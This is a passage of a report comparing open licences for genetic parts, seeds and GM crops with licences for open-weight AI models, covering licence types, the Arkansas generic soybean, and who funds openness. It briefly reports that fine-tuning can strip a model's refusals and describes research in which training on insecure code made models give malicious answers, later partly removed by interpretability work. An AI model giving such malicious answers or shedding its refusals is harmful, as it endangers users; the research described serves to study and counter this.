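# Open Licences for Genetically Engineered Organisms as a Model for Releasing AI Model Weights

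## Genetic parts, seeds and model weights as things to license

An open licence is a set of published terms under which anyone may use, copy and change a work without negotiating with its owner. Programmers developed the idea for software in the 1980s. Since the 2000s, biologists and plant breeders have adapted it to stretches of DNA, laboratory samples and seeds. The journalist Michael Pollan has argued for open-source genetic engineering of food crops. AI developers face a related choice over model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Some companies publish them for anyone to download, and others keep them on their own servers.

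### Parts, crops and weights

A genetic part is a stretch of DNA with a described function, made to be combined with others. One part might switch a gene on, and another might hold the instructions for a fluorescent protein. A BioBrick is a part built to a common assembly standard, which gives every BioBrick the same short sequences at its two ends. The same few enzymes can therefore cut and join any pair, and the joined piece has those ends too, so it can be used in the next assembly. The first public collection, the MIT Registry of Standard Biological Parts, had more than 10,000 parts, according to the undated *Frequently Asked Questions* from the BioBricks Foundation, a US non-profit that promotes shared parts.

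A part exists both as a molecule and as text. The molecule usually sits on a small ring of DNA inside a bacterium, which copies the ring each time it divides, about every twenty minutes in good conditions. The text is perhaps a thousand letters long, short enough to e-mail, and a synthesis company will turn it into DNA for about ten cents a letter. The BioBricks Foundation therefore does not ask contributors for physical material, though it suggests depositing samples of parts that are hard to synthesise. Using a part is the expensive step, because it takes a laboratory, living cells and someone who can get the part to work in them.

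A GM crop variety is a cultivated line to which engineers have added a trait. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans, for instance, carry a bacterial gene for an enzyme that the weedkiller glyphosate does not block. Engineers insert the gene into plant cells, grow whole plants from those cells and keep the plants in which the gene works. Breeders then cross the trait into local varieties. Bringing a new trait to market typically takes more than ten years and more than $100 million, and field trials and regulatory approval account for much of both.

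Soybeans pollinate themselves, so a farmer who saves part of the harvest can sow the same variety, with its engineered trait, the next spring. US growers of patented soybeans usually sign an agreement not to save seed. Sellers of hybrid maize are protected even without a contract, because saved seed grows into an uneven crop. Using a variety takes land and a growing season, as does each round of copying it.

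Model weights are the numbers learned in training that, with a small amount of code, are enough to run an AI model. A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights layer by layer, and produces a probability for each possible next word fragment, or token. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model for programming and office tasks. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and uses 55 billion of them for any one token. At 16 bits each, the full set of parameters takes up about 2.2 terabytes. TrustList's *Ergo*, a software directory entry, lists the file at that size and two compressed versions, the smallest of which is 626 gigabytes. The smallest takes about an hour and a half to download over a one-gigabit connection. Every copy of the weights is exact, which a breeder cannot guarantee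 for seed.

*Untangling AI Openness*, by the legal scholars Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma and the engineer Parth Nobel, warns that open AI poses a security risk because adversaries can use it to skip the years of work and billions of dollars needed to build such a model from scratch. Running a finished model costs far less, though a large one won't run on a home computer. Even the smallest Ergo file needs a server with several specialised chips. Anyone without such a server can rent access to Ergo through Amazon's cloud service, which charges $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, according to TrustList. In Amazon's own tests, an average software task took Ergo 14 minutes and cost $1.41. Weaker models need less hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best model that runs on a single graphics chip 23 points below the top of a widely used capability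 index, and the best that runs on one server 10 points below.

Anyone who has the weights can also alter them. Fine-tuning, the further training of a released model, can add abilities or remove refusals. It takes hours or days, whereas a plant breeder needs several seasons. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). The article, from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes a study by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

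### What an open licence does

Copyright law forbids most copying of a program without the owner's consent, and a patent lets its holder forbid others from using an invention. An open licence gives everyone permission in advance, subject to conditions. A user who breaks them loses that permission, and the owner can sue for infringement. The owner therefore needs a legal right to enforce, which is a problem for both DNA and model weights.

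Licences fall into three families according to what they ask in return.

- Permissive licences let users do almost anything, including closing off their improvements. React, Meta's toolkit for building web pages, carries the MIT licence. A company can build a secret commercial product on it and owes little beyond keeping the copyright notice.
- Share-alike licences, known in software as copyleft, add a duty to pass on derivatives under the same open terms. The Linux kernel is the standard case. A phone maker that ships a modified kernel has to offer its buyers the modified source code under the same licence, the GNU General Public License. A company that modifies the kernel for its own machines and ships nothing owes nothing.
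- Use-restricted licences forbid certain uses. The original software library for JSON, a common data format, came with the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil."

Lawyers have complained about that sentence for years because it defines neither word. It also conflicts with the definition of open source software maintained by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US non-profit that has arbitrated the term since 1998. That definition, which Mozilla reprints, has ten points, one of which bans discrimination against fields of endeavour. A use-restricted licence is therefore open only in the looser sense that anyone can obtain what it covers, though not for every purpose.

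### Open weights and open source AI

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its developer publishes the data and training code. The law firm Cooley warns clients against confusing this with open source. Its *Unlocking the Weights* explains that open-weight licences are increasingly custom documents. They may limit commercial use, require branding or forbid using the model to train a competitor.

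The OSI finalized a separate definition for AI in late 2024. It requires the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some people had pushed to require the data themselves. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that the final text accepts detailed documentation where the developer cannot share the data. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation defends this concession, arguing that developers have no right to distribute much of their training data. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, still sees strong arguments that training data is AI's equivalent of source code.

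Hardly any prominent model meets even the softened standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the OSI asks for. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026, and TechTarget reports that none of the 40 that were not closed qualified as open source AI. Some less advanced models do qualify. In *Open Language Models* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert lists, alongside better-known open-weight families, several models whose makers publish weights, data and code together, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from the volunteer-founded group EleutherAI.

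A farmer can grow a seed and cross it with others without the breeder's notebook explaining how it was made. Similarly, someone who has only a model's weights can run and fine-tune the model, but cannot rebuild it and will struggle to find out what went into it.

### Five instruments for living material

Biologists and breeders have produced five main instruments for sharing under open terms. The instruments take different legal forms because they cover different kinds of material and fall under different bodies of law.

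| Instrument | Date | Author | Object | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiOS ("Biological Open Source") licences | 2005 | Cambia, a non-profit research institute in Australia | Patented methods and materials for engineering plants | Patent and materials licence with a duty to share improvements among licensees |
| BioBrick Public Agreement (BPA) | About 2010 | BioBricks Foundation, United States | Genetic parts | Paired contracts, one for contributors and one for users, built on a non-assertion promise |
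| OSSI pledge | 2014 | Open Source Seed Initiative, a US group of breeders, farmers and academics | Seed of crop varieties | Public pledge that travels with the seed, share-alike in content |
| German Open Source Seed Licence | 2017 | AGRECOL, a German association for sustainable farming | Seed of new varieties | Contract between supplier and recipient, share-alike |
| OpenMTA | 2018 | BioBricks Foundation and OpenPlant, a British research centre | Physical samples such as DNA and cells | Standard material transfer agreement that allows redistribution and commercial use |

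In the table, a non-assertion promise is a binding promise not to enforce one's intellectual property against users. A material transfer agreement (MTA) is a contract that sets the terms for transferring a biological sample from one holder to another. Universities routinely sign MTAs, which usually forbid the recipient from passing the sample on.

The words "licence" and "engineered" both fit this group loosely. The BioBricks Foundation states that the BPA is a contract, not a copyright-based licence, and the German seed licence also works through contract. Breeders have used the OSSI pledge and the German licence for conventionally bred varieties. The BiOS licences, the BPA and the OpenMTA cover methods, parts and samples that someone might use to build a GM crop, rather than finished GM varieties that farmers could grow.

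### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

The strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, November 2026). The strongest from the United States is Amazon's Ergo. Other current open-weight flagships include GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that the French company Mistral released in October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, The Next Web, 2026).

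Neither of the two leaders carries a standard open source licence. The Chinese model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has its own licence, named on its download page. Amazon also set its own terms for Ergo, which the German site KIberblick judges generous but not open source (its *Amazon Ergo* (2026) goes through what they permit). KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*, a trade news item, singles out one condition, which concerns large firms that sell hosted access. The fullest comparison of the Chinese developers' terms is 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) (roughly, "Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free"), an August article on the business site Huxiu.

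| Model | Developer | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Moonshot's own | Moonshot AI |
| Ergo | Amazon | Amazon's own; firms selling hosted access need a separate agreement once group revenue passes $20 million in 12 months | KBY Technologies |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Moonshot's own; a similar clause, also at $20 million | 虎嗅网 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Alibaba's own, with a revenue threshold | 虎嗅网 |
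| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | MiniMax's own, with a threshold of $20 million | 虎嗅网 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | MIT | 虎嗅网 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu | MIT | 虎嗅网 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | 虎嗅网 |

The MIT and Apache licences are permissive. The companies' own licences are use-restricted, but their revenue clauses restrict resale by large hosting firms. Under Kimi K3's terms, as 虎嗅网 points out, a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models owes Moonshot nothing, while a large cloud company may exceed the revenue threshold on its first day of offering K3. Companies that run the model internally are exempt. These clauses protect the developer's income and apply regardless of whether a user means harm. Alibaba's two licences illustrate the commercial logic. The small Qwen model has permissive terms, which attract developers, and the flagship's licence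 has the revenue threshold.

How far these models trail the closed ones depends on how the gap is measured. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. By that method, Raschka (2026) finds in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in early 2025. Other estimates are similar. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and the Hugging Face study that 凤凰网 summarises gives two to five months.

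Such averages obscure large differences between tasks. In the comparison that Amazon published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, against 75.2 for the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Kimi scores 35.7 against 70.2. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, the best open model is Ergo itself, with 20.5 against 72.6. Amazon chose the tests and ran many of them, which is reason for some caution about the exact figures, but such wide gaps on long and scientific work suggest that open models are more than three months behind on the hardest tasks. The true lag may be longer still because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

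### Dual use and the question

Something is dual-use when it has legitimate uses but can also be used to cause serious harm. Work on a virus can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or thieves exploit them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

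Writers on open AI have mostly compared it with open source software, and they often criticise the comparison. Nobel and colleagues argue that the habit of calling a system "open" or "closed" comes from open source software and misleads lawmakers, because an AI system has many components, including computing power, data, weights and the people who operate it, and a developer can open each to a different degree. Their advice to look at components separately also applies to licences. Nobody appears to have compared AI licences with biological ones in detail, so this report does so clause by clause, using the licences, contracts and pledges themselves.

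Most of those documents were meant mainly to stop owners from excluding other people. Publishing the weights of a frontier model immediately achieves much of that, but it also gives the same access to people who intend harm. The question is whether arrangements designed to spread genetic parts and seeds can also govern the release of model weights, and what else is needed where they cannot.

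## Pollan's aim of loosening corporate control, in crops and in AI

Michael Pollan writes about where food comes from, most famously in *The Omnivore's Dilemma*. In May 2009 he gave a talk for the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco non-profit that promotes long-term thinking. According to the foundation's *Michael Pollan -- Deep Agriculture*, he called the American food system unsustainable because it burns ten calories of fossil fuel for every calorie of food it delivers. He spoke only a few sentences about genetic engineering, but they were widely repeated.

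The website Food Tech Connect quotes Pollan as saying that the real key to genetic engineering was "control of intellectual property" in the crops people depend on. He thought that existing GM crops were making agriculture more brittle, but he was "open to learning about" genetic engineering if it were open source and engineers used it to make farming more sustainable. The website itself adds a further reason for open source, that outsiders lacked the freedom to study and test the products of companies like Monsanto, then the largest seller of GM traits. Three months before the talk, 26 American crop researchers had made the same complaint to the Environmental Protection Agency, saying that the agreements buyers accepted with GM seed barred independent research.

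Pollan described an aim but did not draft a licence. He left open who would own the traits, what users would owe in return, and who would pay for a decade of field trials. His aim can still be used to judge any release, which succeeds if the owner makes fewer of the decisions, other people can use the engineering for purposes the owner neglects, and outsiders can study the result.

### Kaufman's Linux for food

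The writer Frederick Kaufman took the idea further in a 2013 article carried by the Bangor Daily News. If Monsanto was the Microsoft of the food supply, he wrote, perhaps the time had come for an agricultural Linux. Kaufman thought food activists were wrong to focus on labelling GM food, because labels leave the company's patents and income intact, while free alternatives would weaken both. He also believed that GM crops could do good that large companies had no reason to pursue, because they would make too little money from cassava, millet or teff, the staples of some of the world's poorest people, or from aubergines that need less insecticide.

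Kaufman saw that free access alone might not be enough. After researchers published the rice genome for anyone to use, private companies used it to develop genetic markers and herbicide targets, then applied for patents on them. A share-alike duty is meant to prevent this, and he pointed to Cambia's BiOS licence for TransBacter, a method of moving genes into plants. But he disliked the prospect of "endlessly replicating armies of anti-licensing licenses", and he ended by asking for an exception for food in intellectual property law. That would require legislation, whereas a breeder can adopt a licence independently.

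The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that argues in favour of GM crops, replied to Pollan the same year. It called him a leading evangelist of open-source biotechnology, though he had said he was open to learning about it. Its main objection was cost. A programmer can write useful software in months for thousands of dollars, while a GM crop costs millions and can take decades, so the companies able to wait that long hold about 80% of GM plant patents. The site attributed much of the expense to regulation, much of which it blamed on anti-GM campaigners.

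One of the site's examples is Golden Rice, which is engineered to supply a precursor of vitamin A. Its developers had made it free for humanitarian use in developing countries, but after more than a decade farmers were still not growing it. Free permission to use a patented trait was evidently not enough to get the crop grown. The site's most hopeful case was a scheme that Syngenta, a large seed company, launched in January 2013. Small breeders could license its traits for a fee, and universities and non-profits could use them in research for free. Syngenta kept the rights and set the terms, so the scheme widened access without giving up the control that worried Pollan.

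### Why the open seed movement turned GM crops away

The Open Source Seed Initiative (OSSI), which began its pledge five years after Pollan's talk, was the obvious organisation to release an open GM crop through. It shares much of his view of the problem. In its *Frequently Asked Questions about OSSI*, the group complains that a farmer who buys maize, soybean, sugar beet or cotton seed in the United States often only rents it for one season, because the licence on the bag forbids saving, replanting and breeding.

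OSSI nevertheless "does not currently accept" varieties with transgenic components, meaning genes that engineers have inserted. It cites the continuing public argument over the ecological effects of GM crops, the close ties between their development and restrictive intellectual property, and discomfort among its own members.

Intellectual property is an odd reason to refuse GM crops, since an open licence would be meant to break the tie between the two. The objection also would not apply to any trait whose patents had expired. The ecological worry and the discomfort would remain, and OSSI has practical reasons to respect them. Eight of its seed company partners have "Organic" or "Organics" in their names, and US organic rules exclude GM seed. A single pledged GM soybean might lose the group more support than it gained. So the people most committed to open seed declined the task Pollan had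 described, and most of those with GM traits to offer were companies that sold them.

### Roundup Ready 1 and the Arkansas soybean

The nearest thing to open GM seed arrived because patents expired. In 1996, Monsanto introduced soybeans that tolerate Roundup, its glyphosate weedkiller. The soybean breeder Bill Schapaugh explained in *Using seed from Roundup Ready 1 soybean varieties after patent expiration* that Monsanto's last patent on this first version of the trait, Roundup Ready 1, was due to expire in 2014, and the last patent held by anyone else in early 2015. He warned farmers that some seed could still be restricted, because a seed company could hold a separate patent on the variety or forbid replanting by contract.

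A public breeder could avoid both problems by making a new variety. Roundup tolerance depends on a single gene, so the breeder can cross a tolerant plant with a good local variety, then keep crossing the offspring that survive the weedkiller with the local variety. After a few years, the plants are almost entirely local, with the one added gene. Andrew Scaboo of the University of Missouri described the method in Nebraska Public Media's *Generic Roundup Ready seeds ready for market* (2015). He wanted to combine the trait with resistance to parasitic worms called nematodes and to local diseases. This comes close to Pollan's hope that other people would use the engineering for their own purposes.

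Pengyin Chen of the University of Arkansas was the first to do this. He had worked with Roundup Ready 1 plants since 2002, and in December 2014 the university released the soybean variety UA 5414RR. Chen says in Seed World's *Living in a Post-Patent World* that the first 1,800 to 2,000 bags sold out quickly. The variety yielded about 7% less than newer Roundup Ready soybeans, and he did not expect it to take much of the market.

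Farmers bought it anyway because of the price. Petrus Seed & Grain, an Arkansas dealer, sold it for $34 a bag, while Monsanto's newer Roundup Ready 2 seed cost $65 to $70, according to *Going Generic* (Unglesbee, 2016). Monsanto's product manager said the newer seed yielded about four more bushels an acre, worth $35 to $40. A bag sows roughly an acre, so in the first year the cheaper seed saved a farmer about as much as the lower yield lost. Farmers could gain only in later years, by replanting saved seed and paying just to clean, treat and store it. Petrus sold 5,000 bags in the first year, some as far away as Nebraska and South Carolina. Jeremy Ross, an agronomist at the university, still guessed that such varieties would take less than 10% of the acreage.

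UA 5414RR was also less open than its reputation suggests. Chen (2016) patented the variety itself, and the university's trustees own the patent. The Arkansas Foundation Seed Program prints a policy with *UA 5715GT*, a later variety, under which the university owns what its breeders produce and buyers must respect its licences and royalties. The policy lets farmers save and clean seed from the university's publicly released soybeans, including the patented ones, for their own replanting. It does not mention breeding from the varieties or require anyone to share improvements. The policy therefore gives farmers most of what Pollan wanted, but it may give rival breeders rather little.

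Newer varieties have since replaced UA 5414RR. UA 5715GT, released in 2016 with a first offering of just 905 bags, averaged 60.8 bushels an acre, nearly three more than its predecessor, according to Miller (2016), *Arkansas glyphosate tolerant soybean offers higher yields*. Another successor, UA54i19GT, yields 4.7 bushels more than UA 5414RR, according to the Arkansas Agricultural Experiment Station's *Soybean Seed*, a catalogue that no longer lists UA 5414RR. The university holds a patent on UA54i19GT too, and its inventors describe the variety in Chen, Mozzoni and Florez Palacios (2023), *Soybean cultivar ‘UA54i19GT’*. The state's *2025 Certified Seed Directory* (2025) lists both successors and two private growers who applied to have seed of them certified. One is Petrus, the dealer that sold UA 5414RR.

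Roundup Ready 1 was also becoming less useful. Weeds were evolving resistance to glyphosate, and Monsanto had undertaken to maintain the trait's export approvals only until 2021. Early that year the Arkansas programme, which had released the first generic GM soybean, announced that it was breeding soybeans with Enlist E3, a trait that tolerates three weedkillers. It had gone back to companies for this trait, licensing it from a partner firm and Corteva, the largest US soybean seed company (Kordsmeier 2021, *Arkansas Agricultural Experiment Station Soybean Breeding Program to expand variety offerings*).

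Generic seed gave farmers a cheaper choice and let public breeders combine the trait with locally important disease resistance, but it barely changed the structure of the industry. In 2018–2020, four companies sold an estimated 78% of US soybean seed, and two of them, Corteva and Bayer (which had bought Monsanto), sold about two-thirds. In Canada, where the patents expired earlier, in 2011, Monsanto's spokeswoman told Seed World that most of the companies licensing the old trait moved to the new one.

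### How far the biological licences have spread

None of the instruments for sharing genetic parts, samples and seed has become standard practice in its field. Use of the BioBrick Public Agreement (BPA) is the hardest to measure. The BioBricks Foundation says academic and industry scientists have contributed "thousands of parts" under it, but gives no date or breakdown, and contributed parts are not necessarily used. Some are available as physical DNA from Addgene, a non-profit repository that sends samples to laboratories. Addgene's *BioBrick Public Agreement Plasmid Collection* highlights a set of DNA switches for starting gene expression and a set of logic gates that work inside cells. The papers it cites for them all date from 2013, which suggests a burst of early contributions more than a steady flow.

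In 2018 Linda Kahl, one of the people behind the OpenMTA, said the goal was for it to become the default option for transferring research materials within five years, according to ISAAA's *OpenMTA to Support Global Innovation in Biotechnology*. By January 2025, the BioBricks Foundation's *OpenMTA Signatories* listed 25 academic and non-profit institutions, 18 companies, 18 community laboratories and 11 individuals. They include Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge, the synthesis company GenScript and the Noor Academy in Zimbabwe. The list is respectable for a voluntary agreement, but most of the world's thousands of research universities are not on it. Signing also commits an institution to very little, because it can still send particular samples under a restrictive agreement.

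OSSI has done best at getting material to ordinary users. In November 2023 it listed over 500 varieties from 50 breeders, according to The Non-GMO Report's *Open Source Seed Initiative (OSSI)* (2023). Its partner page, *Seed Company & Nursery Partners*, listed 78 sellers in 2025. Many are small firms that serve gardeners and market growers, and several specialise in tomatoes. OSSI has barely reached large-scale maize and soybean farming, where the patents and the money are.

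### The case for open weights

Open weights have come closer to Pollan's aim than any GM crop has. Roundup Ready 1 reached public breeders nearly two decades after its launch, by which time its owner had already replaced it. The strongest open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure, and users can download it on the day of release.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the best-known case for release in a public letter in July 2024. He compared Meta's Llama models with Linux, as Kaufman had done with his own subject eleven years earlier, and predicted that open models would overtake closed ones as Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix. A business that rents a closed model depends on the supplier to set the price and rules and to keep the model available, while one that holds the weights can adapt the model, run it on its own machines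 and keep its data there. Zuckerberg had some experience of such dependence, since Apple decides what Meta's apps may do on an iPhone. He also argued that wide release would keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. Beldiman (2026), in *From Software to Models*, adds that collaborative development can produce good results faster and more cheaply than a company working alone.

The strongest argument the evidence supports is that a release cannot easily be undone. The seller of a closed model can withdraw or change it overnight, and every customer has to accept the result. Once customers have downloaded a model, it keeps working and its owner has no practical way to cut them off. This gives them more security than any promise of good behaviour from a closed supplier.

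Prices offer some evidence that open weights loosen corporate control. When the weights are public, any firm with suitable servers can sell access to the model, and competition should push the price towards the cost of running it. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for its open-weight R1 model, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, the most similar closed model. Openness does not explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek set that price itself and R1's design was unusually economical. But rivals could host R1 too, which made it hard for anyone to charge much more. The revenue clauses in the newer licences weaken this competition because they apply to the large hosting firms best placed to undercut the developer.

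Adoption of open models far exceeds anything in biology. Hugging Face counted more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, compared with OSSI's 500 varieties. These figures exaggerate AI's lead, because fine-tuning is much quicker than breeding and many of those models probably have no users besides their makers. But some serve people whom the large developers had neglected. AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, builds models for Southeast Asian languages such as Thai, Tamil and Indonesian. This is roughly what Scaboo wanted to do about Missouri's nematodes, adapting a company's expensive general product to local needs.

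Open weights pass Pollan's test most clearly on research access. Early in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They saw the effect in a closed OpenAI model, which they trained through the company's fine-tuning service, and in an open Qwen model. Later that year Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for the cause inside a Qwen model. After the harmful training, they compared the model's internal activity when it gave malicious answers with its activity when it gave acceptable ones. Removing the pattern that distinguished the two suppressed much of the malicious behaviour. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model, because the supplier returns only text. Soligo and Turner's team also did not need permission from Alibaba, which makes Qwen, whereas the 26 crop scientists had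 needed permission from the seed companies.

Governments see open models as a matter of national independence. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that open models have "geostrategic value", because businesses and universities around the world may come to build on whichever country's models are freely available. The next month Lambert, the AI researcher who catalogues open models, started a campaign for more American ones, arguing that Chinese developers had taken the lead. Open models appeal to smaller countries because a ministry that runs a downloaded model in its own data centre does not have to worry that a foreign company, or that company's government, will switch it off.

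### What release leaves in the same hands

The main reply is that publishing weights does not spread the ability to make them. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that a few large companies control the computing power, data and development tools that AI depends on, and that open models do little to change this. Openness may even help those companies, since outsiders improve the product and learn to use it. Beldiman argues similarly, in more neutral language, that developers who release a model capture the innovations others build on it, and that commercial considerations outweigh any commitment to openness. She still concludes that releases keep some room for innovation that fully closed development would remove.

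Training costs support the critics' view. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, its late-2024 model, cost about $5.6 million. That figure became famous for being so low, but it excluded earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of building a leading model from scratch in the billions. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a trained model but not the means to train another like it. Few people can run it themselves, so most will rent access from a company.

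Open weights have made AI Singapore partly independent of the companies that supply its base models. Its earlier models were built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. It could switch suppliers without asking permission, whereas Arkansas had to negotiate a licence with the owners when it wanted a trait for tolerating three weedkillers. But AI Singapore still chose from a short list, and the companies on that list had decided what the base models learned and which languages they initially handled well.

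The critics are therefore right that control moves to a small number of well-funded releasers. But users of these models have more choice than a soybean farmer does, because about half a dozen developers in China, the United States and France now release large models and compete with one another as well as with the closed companies. Users have also gained control over how they run and adapt a model, though the developer still decides what the next model will be and whether to release it.

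### Who pays for openness

American farmers pay for much of the country's public soybean breeding through a levy called the checkoff. They contribute half a per cent of the price of every bushel they sell, and boards of growers decide how to spend the money. In March 2026, the Arkansas board approved about $4.4 million for 96 research and promotion projects, according to the Arkansas Department of Agriculture's *Arkansas Soybean Promotion Board Approves $4.38 Million in Funding*. That includes some non-scientific spending, such as $206,900 for yield contests. Caio Vieira, who now breeds soybeans for the university, values the levy because it lets his team work on local problems. The share of his breeding material with resistance to root-knot nematode has risen from under 5% to between 35% and 40% in a few years, as Lovett (2026) reports in *Arkansas soybean planting date, breeding studies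 seek to optimize production*.

The levy works because the people who pay it benefit, and because the work it funds, crossing and testing varieties, is affordable. It has never had to cover the invention of a GM trait, which costs more than twenty times the Arkansas board's 2026 budget. Monsanto paid for Roundup Ready 1 and recovered its money under patent before any public breeder released a generic version. Even in ordinary breeding, the university's budget is "a drop in the bucket" beside those of the big seed companies, according to Ross.

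A few AI developers resemble public plant breeders. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, together with its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. They trained it on a publicly funded supercomputer, using text in more than a thousand languages, including Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to give Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, $152 million to build open models for science. The foundation supplied $75 million, and Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people train and run models, supplied the rest. The models from these projects are much more open than the commercial releases but considerably less capable.

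Companies with something else to sell fund the open-weight models near the frontier. Amazon and Alibaba, for example, rent out computing power. Zuckerberg said in his 2024 letter that Meta could afford to give models away because selling access to them was not its business. Such reasons can be sound and still cease to apply when the business changes. A patent expires on a date set by law, so breeders can plan around it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model decides again with each new version whether to release the weights. In July 2025, a year after comparing Llama to Linux, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

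## The legal rights behind an open licence

The conditions in an open licence are enforceable against strangers only if the licence's author has a legal right to exclude them. Programmers get this right automatically, because copyright covers code as soon as someone writes it, without an application or fee.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US case about model railway software, shows why that right matters. Robert Jacobsen managed the open source project that produced the software. Its licence let anyone copy the files if they kept the authors' names and copyright notices. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files and left the notices out. An appeals court held that terms like these can be conditions on the permission to copy, in which case ignoring them infringes copyright. If the terms had been ordinary promises, Jacobsen could have sued only for breach of contract, and it is hard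 to prove a financial loss over something given away.

### Why genetic parts have no copyright

The US Copyright Office has twice refused to register an engineered DNA sequence, the second time on reconsideration in February 2014. Three supporters of DNA copyright had applied to test the idea, which the patent specialist Irving Kayton proposed in 1982. *DNA Copyright in the Administrative State* (Burk, 2018) traces its repeated revival since then. A DNA sequence seems a good candidate for copyright because it is a string of letters, an engineer may have composed it, and a cell carries it out much as a computer carries out a program.

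The Office gave several reasons. The sequence did not fit any category of work in the copyright statute, and the Office did not think it had the power to add one. The sequence was also in effect a recipe for a biological process, and copyright does not cover processes. Finally, it was functional rather than expressive, which made it a matter for patent law.

The applicants published their appeal and a long rebuttal in Holman, Gustafsson and Torrance (2016), *Are Engineered Genetic Sequences Copyrightable?* Their best argument is the comparison with software, which is also functional but can be copyrighted. Burk answers that Congress added programs to the statute in 1980 and has done nothing similar for DNA. Even for programs, courts protect only the expressive features, not the technical functions. An engineered gene has few features without a function in the cell, so copyright would protect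 very little of it. This argument is convincing as a description of current US law.

Patents can cover some engineered parts, but each part needs its own application. The BioBricks Foundation estimated that patenting everything in the MIT registry would cost tens of millions of dollars, which engineers would probably rather spend on making better parts. The foundation therefore gave up on the software model and wrote a contract instead.

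### The BioBrick agreement, step by step

Suppose a university laboratory has built a DNA switch that turns on a gene in the presence of arsenic, and a start-up wants to use the switch in a water test. Under the BPA, the two don't need to negotiate or even know about each other.

1. The laboratory fills in an online form. It describes the switch by part number or sequence, lists any patents or applications it has that cover the switch, and can ask for credit. It also confirms that it has the authority to contribute, which for a university employee may require the employer's approval.
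2. The laboratory makes its non-assertion promise. In the BioBricks Foundation's *The BioBrick™ Contributor Agreement*, this promise is irrevocable and broad. The laboratory may not sue over the switch, threaten to sue, or ask the US International Trade Commission to block imports. It may not even "invite to license", which rules out the polite letter that often comes before a patent suit.
3. The start-up clicks "Agree" on a separate user contract. One click covers every part that any contributor has placed under the BPA.
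4. The start-up uses the switch. It pays nothing except perhaps the cost of making and shipping the DNA. If it sells the water test, it has to make reasonable efforts to display the BPA logo and to credit the laboratory if the laboratory asked for that. It also has to leave any identification tag in place, obey the law and, under a one-line clause in the BioBricks Foundation's user contract, avoid harmful uses.

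The promise covers the laboratory's current and future patents. It protects the start-up's manufacturers, distributors and customers, and it binds whoever takes over the laboratory's rights. However, it covers only the laboratory's own rights, so another company with a patent on arsenic switches can still sue.

The BPA has no share-alike duty, so the start-up can keep its improvements to itself and patent the finished water test. It could then stop the laboratory from selling the same test, although the laboratory could go on using the original switch.

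In step 3, the start-up receives immunity from a lawsuit that the laboratory often could not have brought. Most parts are unpatented, and anyone can use those without agreeing to anything. The promise is still useful because a company planning a product wants to know that no patent will turn up later. But the user's duties have little legal force. A firm that finds the sequence of an unpatented switch in a journal and has it synthesised does not have to credit the laboratory or display a logo. The foundation seems to have understood this, since it asks users for very little.

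### The OpenMTA and the physical sample

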